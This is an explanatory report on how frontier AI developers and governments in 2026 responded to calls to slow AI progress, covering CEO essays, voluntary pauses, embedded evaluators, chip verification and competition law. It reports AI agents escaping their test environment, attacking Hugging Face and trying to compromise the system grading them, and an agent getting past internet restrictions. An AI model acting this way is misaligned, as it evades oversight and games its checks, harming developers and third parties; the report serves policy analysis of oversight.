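Between July and November 2026, employees and leaders of several frontier developers publicly called for AI progress to slow down. They mostly offered advice to governments or to the industry as a whole. They also made some firm commitments about their own conduct, but hardly any about what they would do if their rivals agreed to do the same.

### The employees' letter

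In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi gives the number of signatories as 1,224 and points out that they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

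OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline from The Information listed in The AI Daily Brief. Both companies had already taken similar positions. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that OpenAI said in July that the world would at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

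The companies committed to very little by endorsing the letter, because it called for governments to develop the tools but not for anyone to use them. A developer could have gone further by promising to accept a limit once the tools existed and its main rivals had accepted it too.

Supporters of pacing also mean different things by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a given level of capability. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. It could keep all its staff and chips busy, while under AI Futures Project's definition it might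 have to wait to build more capable AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pauses

Earlier in July, OpenAI had lost control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them escaped their isolated test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

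In August, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Each company paused because of what its own models had done, and neither made its pause conditional on a rival pausing too.

At a staff meeting in the second week of September, Altman told employees that OpenAI could potentially slow the pace of its development, perhaps together with several other developers, but that some might not agree. Bloomberg reported this, citing unnamed people, and The Business Times carried the report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Altman also hoped that other companies would slow down, but the report doesn't mention a promise that OpenAI would slow down if they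 did.

Pachocki had recently gone a little further in public, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had shared safety standards. On 10 September, the day of the Bloomberg report, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to CNA. Slowing releases is narrower than slowing development, because a company can hold back a product while it continues to train and use more capable models internally.

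### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

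Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes researchers can learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, access like an employee's.
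- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and it did so unilaterally. The second step might include capability checkpoints, which a model could pass only after meeting agreed alignment requirements. Holland & Knight add that Amodei suggested limits on computing power, training runs and using AI to improve AI. He didn't commit Anthropic to any particular limit, and he thought some forms of coordination would need government help because of competition law.

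Amodei considered regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI, since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That may explain why he made no offer to rivals on Anthropic's behalf, since a company has less need to say what it would accept without a law if one is coming.

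He described four levels of coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One level was a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he modelled on the American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Compliance would be harder to verify than with missiles, which satellites can count, because nobody can yet tell from outside whether a data centre is training an AI system's successor or answering users' questions.

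### Replies from the other chief executives

In a post the same day, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Amodei's unilateral commitment thus drew a matching one from his main rival within hours. This is some evidence for Amodei's belief that a leading company can influence others by example, although evaluator access is much easier to copy than a slowdown.

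Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He thought existing frontier safety policies focused too much on releasing finished models and missed the risks that arise during development. OpenAI had started writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability". This too was a promise about OpenAI's own conduct. A safety case slows development only if the company holds back a run when the argument is weak.

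Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The news agency ANI reported that Musk replied, "Dario is right". Their endorsements did not commit either company to anything.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. On this view, each company can hold back its own model when it has a reason to, but that would leave the public exposed to any company that did not hold back.

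### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected the idea within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. He also said that whoever wins in AI wins, and has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance, according to Alberto. Amodei had given it grounds for suspicion, because he wants the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. In November, he called for Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese remote access to data centres, as InfoCom reports. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful. But China would give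 up its chance to catch up while the United States tried to make catching up harder. Lopsided bargains of this kind weakened leaders' promises in Helland, Hovi and Sælen's experiment.

The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If so, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing might do more to bring about an agreement than export controls.

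On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Amodei applauded the reporting channel. The channel doesn't limit AI development, but it could give each government some of the evidence it would need before agreeing to a limit.

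Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that signing was voluntary and that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord was the closest developers came in 2026 to a joint commitment, but its measures concern how each company supervises itself and do not set a common pace. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

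### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, soon after Anthropic's stock market listing. He proposed five principles for a law covering companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, and described what Anthropic was already doing about each. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* add further details.

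| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Has begun to assess its internal training and use of models |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power for the authorities to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices |
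| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has had six METR researchers working inside the company since mid-October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, which the regulator could extend | Will try a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Power for the authorities to block training or deployment if safeguards don't match a model's capabilities | Delayed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks |

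The main thing missing from Anthropic's voluntary measures is an outsider who can stop the company, for example by ruling in January that pretraining must wait longer. Amodei hopes competitors will adopt similar measures, but Anthropic doesn't make the length of its delay depend on whether they do.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied with the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care.

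A law will be hard to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve its chances, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico notes.

### How much a waiting period slows progress

Amodei presents the waiting period as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. During the 14 days, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research once it confirms that internal use is safe.

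Suppose a new model lets a company do research twice as fast as the old one did, and the company could finish the next model in 180 days by using it. If researchers must use the old model for the first 14 days, they do only seven days' worth of work and finish seven days late. A 90-day wait would make them 45 days late. To gain the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September, the company would need eight generations of models with 90-day waits, or 52 with 14-day waits.

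A short delay is useful mainly because it lets people examine a new model before it influences the next one. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents a model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed that developers limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argue that AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still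 monitor what models do.

Like Pachocki, they would base the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. OpenAI will publish its own perplexity scores over time, even though they are competitively sensitive. This is a small unilateral commitment that could help a later agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

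Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, in an accompanying post, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about who should decide. Altman and Brockman want shared industry standards and give governments no specific role, although Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September. Amodei wants a law because he doesn't think anyone should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

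In its strongest line, the OpenAI statement says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The statement calls this a commitment that every frontier developer should be willing to make. Like Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, it doesn't depend on what rivals do. OpenAI would also decide for itself when the commitment applied, and the statement gives no test for when people have lost control or are about to.

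### The missing promise

The statements are easier to compare if the speakers' own commitments are kept apart from their recommendations:

| Statement | What the speaker commits to alone | What it would do if others joined | What it urges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | Nothing | Nothing stated | US support for developing the tools to pace AI |
| Altman to staff, September, as reported | Nothing definite | Might slow down | Other developers to slow down |
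| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators | Would presumably accept common limits, but names none | Limits among developers in democracies, and coordination with China |
| Altman, 12 and 14 September | Embedded evaluators, and safety cases before major training runs | No limit named | Consistent federal requirements and shared standards |
| Amodei, 30 November | A delay of at least six weeks and a trial of the 14-day wait | No limit named | A law based on five principles, and tighter export controls |
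| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Publishing perplexity scores, and never building superintelligence at the cost of human control | No limit named | Common limits and safeguards at each threshold |

The third column, where a promise to slow down together belongs, is almost empty. OpenAI could have made its rivals an offer to respond to by writing that it would accept a log-perplexity limit of 0.70 if Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI accepted it too, with an auditor they all trusted.

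Altman and Brockman described the problem that a conditional promise is meant to solve. They complained that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and they want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Competition law may have discouraged them from making such a promise, or they may have been unwilling to settle on a number while the measure was so new.

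### What slowing down cost

OpenAI made its clearest sacrifice in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models so that it could work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman say that this had "a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. Brockman has also said that OpenAI paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

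These pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than they look. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and the September pause followed another security failure. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Such failures give a company good commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair its systems, even if it doesn't care about the pace of AI development.

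Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model is better evidence because, by Amodei's account, no safety incident forced it. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could cut its lead by nearly half.

The actual loss is probably smaller. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The reassigned staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Better security helps protect Anthropic's model weights from theft, which partly offsets the lost time.

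Both companies continued to release frontier models after September and said they meant to slow down, not stop, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have thought six weeks would do the company little harm, but they may also have been reacting to his description of how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day.

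### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. The company was also preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public.

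The American Conservative calls the result a cartel. It argues that established companies can afford to comply with new rules and start-ups can't, and that the rules might also hurt openly available models, which could be a serious long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have similar doubts about giving the leading developers an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The economist George Stigler argued more generally half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

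Parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit this explanation well. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. An industry trying to protect itself would normally oppose both. His law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but still cover any that were close to catching up with Anthropic.

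The charge of self-interest has more force against a joint slowdown than a unilateral one, because a leading company keeps its lead if every company stops for six weeks but loses ground if it stops alone. A company that cared only about its lead would therefore call for joint limits and never delay anything by itself. Anthropic has called for joint limits and also delayed a model, so self-interest can't easily explain everything it did. But the delay was short, and Amodei revealed it only after the listing.

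### Critics who want more than pacing

Other critics object that slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's second essay by saying the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

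Thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain a company determined to get around them. A developer could comply only on paper with a requirement for risk assessments, and tests change little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access for evaluators, because both companies still want to protect their intellectual property. Karpf objects similarly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

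Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Thezvi's most useful challenge is to ask him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would disappear if those states paused too, but his other two reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would remain.

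If Amodei answered yes, Anthropic could promise to stop once named rivals and governments agreed to do the same. A no would mean that Anthropic wouldn't pause even if its rivals cooperated fully. In September, he listed a full pause among the possible levels of coordination with China, but he hasn't said what would have to happen for Anthropic to support one.

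## Checking rivals' conduct, and the limits of competition law

A developer that promises to match careful rivals has to find out whether they are careful. Rivals have commercial reasons to hide most of the information it would need, and competition law restricts what competitors may tell one another and agree on.

### What a developer can see of its rivals

To get the strong evidence its matching promise requires, Anthropic would need to know which models each competitor has or is training, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and how the competitor uses its models internally.

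Released models are the easiest to check because anyone with an account can test them. Outsiders can learn about unreleased models only if the company talks about them or an employee leaks information, and a rival's best internal model may be much more capable than its best public one.

Training runs need large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has, but they cannot tell what the company is using it for.

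Outsiders can also test whether a company's released model refuses dangerous requests. But they can't test how well the company protects its model weights from theft, or whether anyone reads the logs of its AI agents, so they mostly have to rely on what it publishes about these practices.

Internal use is the hardest to observe. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If this allegation is even roughly right, OpenAI's rivals probably knew about only a few of them. A secret breach of an agreement on internal use might easily go unnoticed more than half the time, which was enough to make the bargain fail in the simple game between two developers.

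### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could reveal some of what outsiders can't see. In his September pledge, Amodei gave them the job of checking whether a company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of its models and training processes. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

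Amodei's precedent comes from banking, where regulators place examiners in large banks' offices to spot dangerous risk-taking early, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and, as Gyges points out, can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

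A month later, Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

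Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share these details when they matter enough.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. These terms are considerably better than the previous ones, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The METR reviewers saw only the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept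 all their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known about it.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

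### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Each agreement has its own task and terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research and Transluce give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

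| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |
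| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. OpenAI employees who aren't on a pre-approved list can approach Apollo's evaluators, but the evaluators must then involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

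Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Both statements come from an NPR report that HeadTopics republished as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

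Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

The complaint is fair, since OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. But the evaluators won the right to describe their limits, so readers will know where some of the gaps are. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

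Even complete access would not guarantee that evaluators noticed everything. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

### What rivals learn from the evaluators

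These arrangements don't yet give Anthropic the evidence about OpenAI that its matching promise requires. METR's reports will help OpenAI judge Anthropic, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which rivals can't test themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to other developers. METR works with both companies, but Anthropic bars even METR researchers on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

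Anthropic would also need evidence about Google DeepMind, xAI and any Chinese developer close to building a highly capable model, and any of them could refuse to let evaluators in.

Evaluators could help rivals more by applying the same standard at every company and publishing only whether each one met it. Each company would then learn whether it was now obliged to be as careful as its rivals, without learning trade secrets such as how they trained their models.

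### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to rely on evaluators whom companies choose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), proposes checks that such governments could use. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

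The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The prohibition would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use current models.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would first find the AI chips that already exist. Its intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Finally, inspectors would monitor the chips in use, first checking whether they are training new models or running existing ones.

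A low limit on training compute is much harder to verify than a high one, because fewer hidden chips are enough to break it. Suppose a country has a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and inspectors account for 99.9 per cent of them. The missing 1,000 could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and even 100 could do it in less than four months. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, those 100 chips would need about 32 years. However, a small breach of a low limit also matters less, because the resulting model may be no better than those already in use.

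This safety margin shrinks as researchers find ways to train better models with the same computing power. The draft would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably its weakest check, because a few researchers can work out a better training method on ordinary computers, without the factories and power stations that chips need.

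| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Dangerous abilities and weak refusals | Internal models, security and training | In regular use |
| Embedded evaluators | Misaligned behaviour, incidents and broken safety procedures | Whatever the company withholds or the evaluators overlook | Early arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
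| Chip accounting | Large undeclared clusters and smuggled chips | Small clusters and better training methods | Proposed, with much of the necessary data available |
| Data-centre inspection | Prohibited training on declared chips | Hidden sites and training disguised as ordinary use | Proposed, with no agreed inspection rules |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and prohibited research | Small teams whose members stay silent | Possible now, but dependent on legal protection |

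Inspectors would have particular trouble identifying reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Much of it consists of generating text, so from outside it can look like answering users. Inspectors would probably need to examine the software as well as electricity use, and examining the software might expose trade or military secrets.

Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could undermine it. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also lay out a staged version that starts with smaller steps. The early stages are the useful ones for a developer's promise, because a company can't inspect a Chinese data centre but could report its own chips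 and let inspectors practise on its own buildings.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Even if developers could check on one another, they might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements among rivals to produce less are a classic example. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output or a way to slow innovation.

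Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's equivalent, expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development. A shared cap on training runs would come close to doing both.

Good intentions may not help the developers much. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its members' stated motive. He thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. They could instead have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

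A shared standard might require every developer to protect its model weights against state hackers before training a more capable model. Each company could then advance as fast as its security allowed. An agreed limit on output would stop all of them at the same point, even one that had already secured its weights. The standard is easier to defend under competition law because companies can still compete to meet it sooner. Pachocki's proposal falls between the two because it sets a limit but lets developers exceed it once they reach a safety milestone.

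Standards carry legal risks too. Carmakers in Europe worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, Clubic reports. A safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it. *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence when a competitor's model may pass it.

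David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He also argues that they are protected by the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows companies to accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity. His argument is stronger for a pause while developers fix a shared security flaw than for a permanent cap, because the cap would be the purpose of the agreement and not a side effect.

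The legal risk also depends on the form of the promise. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period involves no agreement with anyone. Its matching clause is probably fairly safe too, because the company decides alone, based on what it observes. A public offer to stop at a set limit if named rivals do the same is riskier, since their acceptance could look like an agreement. Joint lobbying for a law is generally legal in the United States, even when the law would restrict competition, so a promise to support regulation is among the safest that developers can make together.

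### Possible exemptions

Congress could pass a law exempting certain safety agreements from competition law. That would give companies the most certainty because it could also protect them from lawsuits by customers and competitors. If Congress set the limit itself, developers could obey it without needing an agreement.

Even without a new law, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer doesn't stop anyone else from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages that companies owe over some joint research, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial.

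American agencies could also publish guidance. In 2014 they stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that statement a useful model for reporting dangers and vulnerabilities. But it may not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued it when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared.

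### What the companies asked for

Amodei asked Washington for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Governments would only have to permit these conversations, not join them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

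Altman had written in September that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Lehane may well be right about that, and OpenAI can write its own safety cases without anyone's permission. But neither his statement nor Altman's shows that the companies could lawfully agree on a common limit.

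Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded to Amodei's essay within days. Speaking for himself, he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. According to Mondaq, he suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Two officials from the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption.

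Officials who say the law already permits cooperation on safety haven't said whether it permits rivals to cap their training runs, which is the hardest case. A developer that wanted to find out could accept Woodward's offer and submit a specific limit, with its trigger and method of checking, for a business review.

Europe offers developers less help than the United States does. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal protection for standards agreed among competitors concerns sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits to consumers and technical progress justify its restrictions. A developer that sells its models in Europe could therefore be fined there even if it had an American waiver.

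## What holds a developer to its promise

A developer has to do little to keep a conditional promise until the condition is met. It may then have to stop work on a model that has cost it billions, because of a document it wrote itself and can usually rewrite. Its staff, its customers, its board or the law might hold it to its word. Most of these have more influence over the safeguards a company uses today than over whether it keeps a promise to act if its rivals do too.

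### Reputation and changes that nobody notices

Breaking a promise, including one about joint action, can damage a company's reputation even if the promise isn't legally binding. Employees probably do the most to hold a company to its promises. AI researchers are scarce, they can leave for a rival, and they often learn of a breach before anyone outside does. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most companies promise much less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave only four of twelve developers high marks for protecting staff who speak up. But many employees own shares in their company, which could lose value if it stops development while its rivals continue.

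Customers are a weaker check on developers. A business that buys access to a model wants it to be reliable and secure, but it gains little directly from the developer's promise to slow down alongside rivals, and it may prefer to get the next model sooner.

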